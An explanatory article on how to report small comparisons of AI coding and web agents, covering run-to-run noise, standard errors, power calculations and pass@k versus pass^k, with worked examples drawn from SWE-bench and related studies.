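# Reporting small comparisons of AI agents: pooled trials, outlier filters and run-to-run noise

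## What an agent comparison measures and where its noise comes from

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of budget. Developers compare agents by giving them the same tasks and scoring the results. But an agent rarely does the same thing twice, so part of any difference between two agents' scores is luck. Statistical methods estimate how much of the difference is luck.

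Suppose a team wants to know whether a new prompt helps its coding agent. It collects 20 programming tasks, each with automatic tests that pass or fail, and tests the agent on every task five times with the old prompt and five times with the new one. Each attempt is a trial. The team is comparing two configurations, or arms, each of which is a complete system of model, prompt, tools, settings and harness. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when it stops. A run of the benchmark is one trial on each of the 20 tasks, so the team has five runs and 100 trials per arm.

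The agent passes 50 of its 100 trials with the old prompt and 60 with the new one. On one of the 20 tasks, it goes from two passes in five trials to four in five. The per-task delta is the difference between the configurations on a single task, averaged over its trials. For this task it is 40 percentage points. The aggregate delta, averaged over all 20 tasks, is 10 percentage points. The aggregate delta can be positive even when many per-task deltas are negative. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 104 simulated booking tasks. The mean pass rate rose by 9.3 points, but the observed rate fell on 24 of the tasks and stayed the same on 18.

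A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, or 20 percent in relative terms, so "a 10% improvement" on 50% could mean a rise to 60% or to 55%. For tokens, cost and time, people usually give the relative figure.

### Why identical trials differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and normally draws one token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a support agent facing a refund dispute. The agent looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with 0.20, asks for clarification with 0.14 and refuses with 0.02, so it starts with something other than the lookup in about 36% of trials. A different draw may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it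 can change an agent's tool call, and therefore the information the model reads before its next step.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The same request often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the text should in principle repeat exactly. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

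The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order of addition changes with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding error determines which one the model picks. When the company switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

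Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding can change scores. They ran the same models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics-card type, card count and batch size. For one small reasoning model from early 2025, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a short mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. The variation disappeared with higher-precision arithmetic. This result shows that rounding can matter, but it is not an estimate of the effect on current agents. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads happen to finish. Thinking Machines reply that the routines are repeatable for any given batch and that the variation comes from changes in the batch.

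Few teams can control any of this. Anthropic returns an error if a user sets a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) points out that no team using a hosted model can hold the service constant, because the provider may change the software build or the routing at any time.

Small differences between runs add up over a long task. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) set the temperature to zero on a benchmark of 1,000 web-development tasks to make its results reproducible, but reports that some variance remained. The tasks come in sequences of 20, and an agent that fails a task twice doesn't attempt the rest of the sequence, so failing one early task can change several results.

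The environment also adds noise, because web agents run into timeouts, slow pages and server errors. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a plain web agent could beat an agent with an added module in one run and lose to it in another, with the same step budget. Grading can also vary when a language model does it. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), grading the same recorded trials three times gave success rates up to 1.9 points apart.

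Run-to-run noise is the variation between trials of one configuration on one task. Milletarì and Kundu cite measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, in which this noise was comparable in size to small reported improvements.

### Standard error, significance and power

If the team with the new prompt repeated its whole experiment many times, the aggregate delta might be 10 points the first time, 3 the next and 14 after that. The standard error is the typical distance between one such estimate and the average of the estimates over many repetitions. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from an estimate gives a 95% confidence interval. If the interval were recalculated in each repetition, it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100.

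A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the configurations were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this probability is below 5%. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), chance produces a difference of more than one standard error 32% of the time, more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, and more than five standard errors less than once in a million.

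A result that misses this threshold does not show that the configurations are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires the real difference to be about 2.8 standard errors.

### Miller's framework

Much of current practice in language-model evaluation goes back to Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which brought standard methods from the social sciences to the field. Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on a question is the sum of the average the model would reach over endlessly many attempts at it and a random part that averages to zero. The total variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of these two parts. (Variance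 is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.) *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same split to agents and reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between tasks.

An evaluator learns less from ten questions about one passage of text than from ten questions about ten passages, because answers about the same passage are related. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. Repeated trials of one task are also related, so Miller warns against pooling them as if each were a new question.

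When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between their scores on each question and then averages those differences. This cancels out question difficulty to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, puts the correlation between leading models' question scores at 0.3 to 0.7. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that without pairing, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduces it to 2 to 4.

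Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a planned comparison needs. The worked example puts the number needed to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power at 969, but the correct number is about 727. The example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, so the variance of the differences should be 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9. The paper's rule of thumb that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore conservative.

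Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where the service allows it, because doing so changes the system under test and can shift the noise from individual answers to differences between questions. For example, if a model's chance of being right on true/false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero makes every question a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. More attempts per question can average out randomness in the answers, but not differences between questions.

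According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, few of these methods were new in 2024, and evaluators still apply them unevenly.

### The variance of an aggregate delta

For N tasks and T trials per arm on each task, Miller's framework gives:

variance of the aggregate delta = D/N + (a + b)/(N × T)

Here D is the variance of the true per-task deltas, the ones we would measure with unlimited trials. It is zero if the new prompt helps equally on every task and large if it helps on some and hurts on others. The within-task variances of the two arms, a and b, measure how widely single trials scatter around their task's average. The observed delta on one task is its true delta plus the noise from two averages, each over T trials, so its variance is D + a/T + b/T. Averaging over N independent tasks divides this variance by N, and the standard error is the square root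 of the result.

For pass/fail scores, a task with true pass rate p has within-task variance p × (1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves the task half the time, is 0.2 at a pass rate of about 28% or 72%, and is zero when the agent always or never solves the task. The formula that uses this variance also works for tokens, cost or time, but the team then estimates the variances from its trials.

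For the team with the new prompt, N is 20 and T is 5. Suppose the within-task variance is 0.2 in each arm and the true deltas have a standard deviation of 0.15 (15 percentage points), so D is 0.0225. Then D/N is 0.0225/20 = 0.001125, and the run-to-run part is 0.4/100 = 0.004. Their sum is 0.005125, and its square root is 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points.

The observed delta of 10 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from −4 to +24 points. With only 20 tasks, the proper interval is slightly wider. If the new prompt really is 10 points better, an experiment of this size has a 29% chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power would require either a real difference of about 20 points or about 81 tasks with five trials per arm on each. Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the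 variance, while adding trials per task shrinks only the run-to-run part.

The single task that went from two passes to four, with five trials per arm, improved by 40 points. Run-to-run noise alone gives that difference a standard error of 28 points, so the improvement is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

A within-task variance of 0.2 suits tasks of medium difficulty, but many test suites have few of those. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The reported spread implies an average within-task variance of about 0.05, a quarter of the value in the example. A team should estimate this variance from its own repeated trials, because the result of the comparison can depend on it.

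### These tasks, or tasks like these

If the team wants to know which prompt is better on exactly these 20 tasks, D/N drops out of the formula, because a repeat of the experiment would use the same tasks with the same true deltas. If the team wants to know which prompt is better on tasks like these, D/N stays, because another sample of 20 tasks would have different true deltas. The table gives the standard error for both questions, first with the example's within-task variance and then with the lower value.

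| Question | Within-task variance per arm | Standard error (points) | A 10-point delta in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on tasks like these? | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Better on exactly these tasks? | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Better on tasks like these? | 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Better on exactly these tasks? | 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With enough trials, the team can estimate the result on these 20 tasks as precisely as it likes. But more trials cannot bring the standard error for similar tasks in general below 3.4 points (0.15 divided by the square root of 20).

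The two answers differ much more for a single configuration's score, because no pairing cancels the differences in task difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and true pass rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error of the mean pass rate was 0.073 for the population of tasks and 0.020 for the 20 tasks themselves. Pooling all 400 trials as if they were independent gave 0.025, which is too small for the population and too large for the 20 tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a similar finding from real code evaluations, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

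Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should, by default, measure performance on the questions in the test or ability more generally. Wang accepts the narrower aim only where the specific questions are themselves the goal, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt at a famous open problem. If model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, both without any randomness, B is certainly better on those 100. But the choice of questions gives each model's score a standard deviation of about 5 correct answers, so the result is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. Ye considers the fixed set the proper target whenever the claim concerns a published benchmark or two models on the same problems.

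The disagreement is about what readers will take the score to mean, not about the mathematics. Hardly anyone reads a benchmark result as applying only to the tasks tested, so Wang's default seems safer for published comparisons. But a team that reruns the same test suite before every release has good reason to ask only about those tasks.

Either way, a paper should state which sources of variation its error bars cover. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and extend 32 web applications, states that its standard deviations over three full repeats capture only run-to-run variation, not variation from the choice of applications. Two Claude models in the benchmark differ by 0.001 in overall grade, while each varies by about 0.025 between repeats, so their order is not meaningful even for these 32 applications.

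Answering the broader question also requires assuming that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, which is seldom true in small comparisons. Teams tend to pick tasks by hand, often from one repository or one kind of bug. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and the 7.2 points in the example do not account for this problem.

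## Ten identical runs of a 500-task coding benchmark

The size of run-to-run noise depends on the agent and the tasks, so it has to be measured. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, whereas most published scores come from a single run. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is a real issue from a software project. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests determine whether it has solved the issue.

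The researchers tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a general open-weight model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal program the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, a richer one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's developer recommends and again at temperature zero. That makes 12 configurations, 120 runs and 60,000 trials.

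The standard deviation between runs of the same configuration ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between its best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table lists half of the configurations.

| Model | Harness | Temperature | Mean pass rate | Standard deviation (points) | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
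| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 60.6% | 66.6% |

The harness mattered far more than luck. At its recommended temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

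Temperature zero did not reduce the noise. The standard deviation was larger at temperature zero for four of the six combinations of model and harness, and unchanged for the other two. This is only weak evidence that temperature zero adds noise, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Over all six combinations, chance would produce a change of this size about 16% of the time.

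At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym. Miller warned that lowering the temperature changes the system under test, and this is a clear case. A team that chose temperature zero to reduce noise would have measured a much worse agent with about as much noise.

### How two identical trials come apart

A trajectory is the full record of a trial, including everything the model wrote and the tools returned. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token and noted where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

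One example is a task from Django, a Python web framework. The agent has to change the Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first trial, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

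Each token depends on the text before it, so a rounding error can lead to a different result. But a single pair of trials cannot show that this phrase decided the outcome. Testing that would require restarting many trials from each version of the sentence and comparing the pass rates.

Early splits are also much more common than different outcomes. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 independent tasks implies that two runs disagree on a little over a fifth of them. Yang and colleagues counted disagreements between paired runs on their web-development tasks at temperature zero, and found that the runs disagreed on 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for another. Some of that disagreement may not be noise, because in one run of each pair a simulated user gave feedback after a failed first attempt. They compared only first attempts, but successful feedback could still affect which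 later tasks the agent reached.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier, because small differences have more time to grow. Their experiment does not test this.

### Why the range is a poor error bar

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) uses the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points to argue that improvements of 2 to 3 points fit within the variation between single runs. The conclusion is reasonable, but the gap between the best and worst runs is a poor error bar. Extra runs can widen it but never narrow it, so a team that does more runs to measure more carefully will tend to report a wider range.

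Engineers who monitor production lines have long used tables of this growth. JMP (2026), a maker of statistics software, defines their factor d2 as the expected range of n independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The second column below comes from the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The other two columns apply d2 to an agent whose runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

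| Runs | Expected range in standard deviations | Expected range (points) | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 3.931 | 5.9 | 0.30 |

With more runs, the range widens while the mean becomes more precise. The measurements of Bjarnason and colleagues fit the table. In their 12 configurations, the range was 2.9 to 3.8 times the standard deviation, and 3.3 times on average. So reporting the range adds little if the standard deviation and the number of runs are already given.

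The standard deviation is also more useful for comparing agents. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, at least 3 points about 16% of the time and at least 4.2 points 5% of the time. An improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent is better, as Bjarnason and colleagues warn.

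The difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 0.67 points, so a gap of 2 points is three standard errors. Jarmak advises teams not to credit a difference smaller than their run-to-run spread. Taken literally, this rule ignores the gain from averaging, and a team that followed it could never credit a real 1-point improvement, however many runs it did. Jarmak gives sounder advice in saying that the published spread is not a universal constant and that teams should measure their own.

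### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each arm gets n full runs of the benchmark, and single-run scores have the same standard deviation, sd, in both arms. The mean of n runs has variance sd²/n. The difference between the two means has variance 2 × sd²/n, so its standard error is sd × √(2/n).

If the real difference, delta, were exactly at the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the experiment would detect it only half the time, because the observed difference falls below the real one as often as above it. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, delta must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

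n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd²/delta²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 15.68 × 2.25 = 35.3 runs per arm, rounded up to 36. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 8.8, rounded up to 9. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table gives the results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in the study. The paper labels the improvements "1%", "2%" and "5%", but they are percentage points.

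| Standard deviation of a run (points) | Runs per arm to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |

Thirty-six runs per arm would mean 36,000 trials for a single comparison, more than half of the entire study.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula treats the standard deviation as known. A team that estimates it from the same runs needs a t-test, which has a higher threshold for small samples and raises the required number of runs from 36 and 9 to about 37 and 10. A team with one run per arm can't estimate the standard deviation from its own runs and must use a figure from elsewhere.

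The number of runs needed is even more uncertain. If ten pilot runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.0 to 2.7 points, so detecting a 1-point difference could take from 17 to 118 runs per arm. With three pilot runs, the interval's upper limit is more than six times the estimated standard deviation.

The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for 12 configurations, and 11 passed at the 5% level. The one failure is little cause for concern, because 12 such tests on normal data would produce at least one failure 46% of the time.

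A more serious limitation is that all ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so their standard deviation measures only run-to-run noise. The formula therefore gives the number of runs needed to show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on similar tasks in general.

Suppose the true per-task deltas have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the example of the team with the new prompt. Over 500 tasks, this variation contributes a standard error of 15/√500 = 0.67 points. Run-to-run noise with nine runs per arm contributes another 0.71 points, and the two combine in quadrature to 0.97. Power to detect a real 2-point improvement then falls from 80% to about 54%. For a 1-point improvement with 36 runs per arm, power is about 26%, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to 32%.

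Repetition helps even less for a single agent's score. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. When this score is used to estimate the agent's pass rate on similar tasks in general, the standard error is 2.1 points with one run and 1.6 with ten, and would be 1.5 with unlimited runs.

### Success at least once and success every time

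An average over ten runs doesn't show how the passes are spread over the tasks. Two other measures, both averaged over tasks, show this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

Pass@k is common in code generation, where a developer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of tool-using agents that talk to simulated users, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to handle the same request correctly every time.

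If an agent passes c of m trials on a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible sets of k trials that contain only failures. In the second, it is the share that contain only successes. For example, if an agent passes three of ten trials, there are 252 possible sets of five. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. With only three successes, no set of five can contain only successes, so pass^5 is zero.

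*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed pass rate p into the simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75. In two trials, the observed rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The simpler expression then gives 0, 0.75 or 1, which averages 0.625, while the formula above gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages 0.75. For pass^k, the similar shortcut p^k is too high on average, at 0.375 in this example when the true value is 0.25.

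In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The table compares it with three imaginary agents that have almost the same average. The second imaginary agent comes from an example by Milletarì and Kundu in which three quarters of the tasks are hard for the agent and one quarter are easy.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five out of five |
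|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 35% of the time | 35% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Solves three quarters of tasks 20% of the time, the rest 80% of the time | 35% | 75% | 8% |
| Always solves 35% of tasks, never the rest | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

These agents have the same pooled average, but they suit different users. Someone who can check the results and try again would prefer the first, while someone who needs the same jobs to work every day would prefer the third. Pass@k overstates an agent's usefulness if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. On a benchmark, tests identify the successful attempts, but ordinary work may have no such tests.

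The largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic measures is at least 37.4 points (52.9 − 15.5, for DeepSWE-preview), not the 24.9 points given in the paper's introduction and conclusion. The 24.9 figure is the largest gain from one attempt to the best of five, which Devstral-2 made in R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

The paper also suggests that better models are more consistent, since Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a gap of only 27.1 points (76.2% against 49.1%). But the same model had that record gain from retries when it ran in the other harness, so consistency seems to depend on the whole configuration.

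### Later measurements on stronger models

Later in 2026, other groups repeated full runs of SWE-bench Verified with stronger agents and found less noise. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 85.0%, 86.0%, 84.4% and 84.8%, a standard deviation of 0.68 points. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents search a project's past changes. Five runs of it with the model MiniMax M2.5 averaged 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points and a range of 1.0 points.

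Small differences are easier to detect with so little noise, but only where both arms are this stable. Yin and colleagues ran their baseline once, and it scored 76.4%. The gap of 3.6 points would be more than two standard errors even if the baseline's standard deviation were 1.5 points, so the improvement on these tasks is fairly secure. The paper also reports that replacing the system's graph search with ordinary semantic search lowered the score by 0.8 points, but that result is not as secure. It rests on one run of each version, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors even if both versions have a standard deviation of 0.37 points.

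Only tasks that a model solves in some runs and fails in others add noise. SWE-bench Verified has few of these left for Opus 4.8, so the lower noise does not show that stronger models are inherently steadier. Opus 4.8 solved 395 tasks in all four runs and 51 in none, which leaves 54 with mixed results. The pass counts on those 54 tasks imply a standard deviation of 0.76 points, close to the 0.68 that Ma and colleagues observed.

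They also had the same model write formal specifications (precise mathematical descriptions of what the code must do) for all 500 issues. On average, 49.6% passed an audit by other models. Results were mixed on 243 issues, and the standard deviation rose to 1.26 points, though some of this variation may come from the auditors.

A weak agent's score can also vary little from run to run, because the agent fails the same tasks every time. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* solved about 19.5% of its trials. With that same 19.5% chance of success on every trial, the standard deviation of its score over 512 trials would have been 1.75 points. The standard deviation calculated from the variation within tasks was only 1.01 points.

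Long tasks can produce much more noise. *XRepoSkill* (2026) reports four runs of a simple agent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks (not the model DeepSWE-preview). The agent solved 77.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.7% every time. If a 500-task benchmark had the same share of mixed results, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 points. The longer tasks may explain the extra noise, but the model and the difficulty of the tasks also differ.

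An agent can have a middling average with few mixed results. Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-SWE*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on 236 issues from robot software. It averaged 56.5%, but only 20 tasks had mixed results. The table compares these measurements. The number of runs affects the comparison because more attempts give a task more chances to show a mixed result.

| Configuration | Attempts per task | Average | At least once | Every time | Mixed |
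|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fixing issues (Ma and colleagues) | 4 | 85.1% | 89.8% | 79.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing specifications (Ma and colleagues) | 4 | 49.6% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 48.6% |
| Simple agent on long tasks (*XRepoSkill*) | 4 | 45.6% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on robot software (Haratian and colleagues) | 3 | 56.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% | 8.5% |

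For both Claude models, the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty to the score than run-to-run noise does. Ma and colleagues put the 95% interval for one 500-task run at about ±3.1 points, a standard error of 1.6, which is more than twice the standard deviation between runs. For Opus 5.5, Haratian and colleagues resampled their 236 tasks and got an interval of 50.7% to 62.4%, a standard error of about 3 points. Judging from the 20 mixed tasks, run-to-run noise contributes only about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the three-run average.

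Run-to-run noise also grows as the number of tasks shrinks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It scored 90.8% ± 1.8, counting partial credit. If the 1.8 points are a standard deviation, it would be about 0.6 points on 500 similar tasks.

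## One task repeated 52 times: can a ten percent difference be seen?

A team that wants an agent for one particular job can only repeat that job, not average over hundreds of tasks. To measure how much the results would vary, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents do the same machine-learning job 584 times, with each run as a single trial.

The agent starts from a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline, the route and the departure time. It can rewrite the training code and try up to 40 versions. It trains on 100,000 flights from 2005 and checks its progress on 100,000 from 2006. The researchers then score the version it leaves behind on a million other flights from 2006, which the agent never sees.

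The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The starting program scores 0.7148. The choice of test flights adds a standard error of about 0.0005, and retraining the same program moves its score by about 0.0002. Almost all the variation between trials therefore comes from the agents and the hosted models behind them.

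The researchers first tested six harnesses on six model endpoints (a model as offered by one hosting service), with three trials of each combination. They then paired three harnesses that had done well (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They ran these six configurations 52 times each, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They also ran the three harnesses another 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash.

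### More noise than difference

The table shows the six configurations. It leaves out ten of the 312 trials, whose programs broke the task's data rules.

| Harness and model | Trials | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
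| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The median standard deviation between trials of one configuration is 0.0107, which is more than the 0.0095 between the best and worst averages.

The differences between the configurations are real, but small compared with the variation from one trial to the next. Each average rests on about 50 trials, so its standard error is about 0.0015, and the averages of six equally good configurations would typically span about 0.004. The observed span is more than twice that.

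The noise, 0.0107, is also large compared with the agents' gains. It is about two fifths of the six configurations' average improvement over the starting program, which was 0.026. Still, every trial that kept to the rules beat the starting program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. So a team that only wants to know whether an agent helps with this job would probably get the right answer from one trial.

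Comparing two agents is much harder. For pairs of configurations on the same model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the average of every possible set of three trials from one with the average of every possible set of three from the other. The weaker configuration came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These figures are close to what the standard error predicts. The difference between two three-trial averages has a standard error of 0.0107 × √(2/3) = 0.0087. The widest gap between two harnesses on the same model is 0.0053, or about 0.6 standard errors. If that is the true gap and the noise is normally distributed, the weaker harness would come out ahead in about 27% of such comparisons.

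The broad survey had only three trials per combination and could hardly separate the harnesses on four of its six endpoints. On those four, the gap between the best and worst harness was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between the best and worst trial of a single harness. Chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.9. On the other two endpoints the ratios were 1.9 and 3.0, in each case because one harness used little of its computing budget, a fault large enough to show up in three trials. According to the paper, three trials are enough to distinguish two harnesses chosen in advance if they differ by about 0.02, which is twice the span of all six averages in the table.

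### How many trials would separate the agents

The researchers estimate the number of trials needed per arm as 16 × sd²/gap², the formula from the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues with 15.68 rounded up. The last row below applies it to a smaller gap in the same data.

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Gap in standard deviations | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash, all three harnesses | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
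| pi against Hermes on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| pi against OpenCode on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 0.5 | 66 |
| OpenCode against pi on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |
| OpenCode against Hermes on GLM-5.3 | 0.0009 | 0.1 | about 2,000 |

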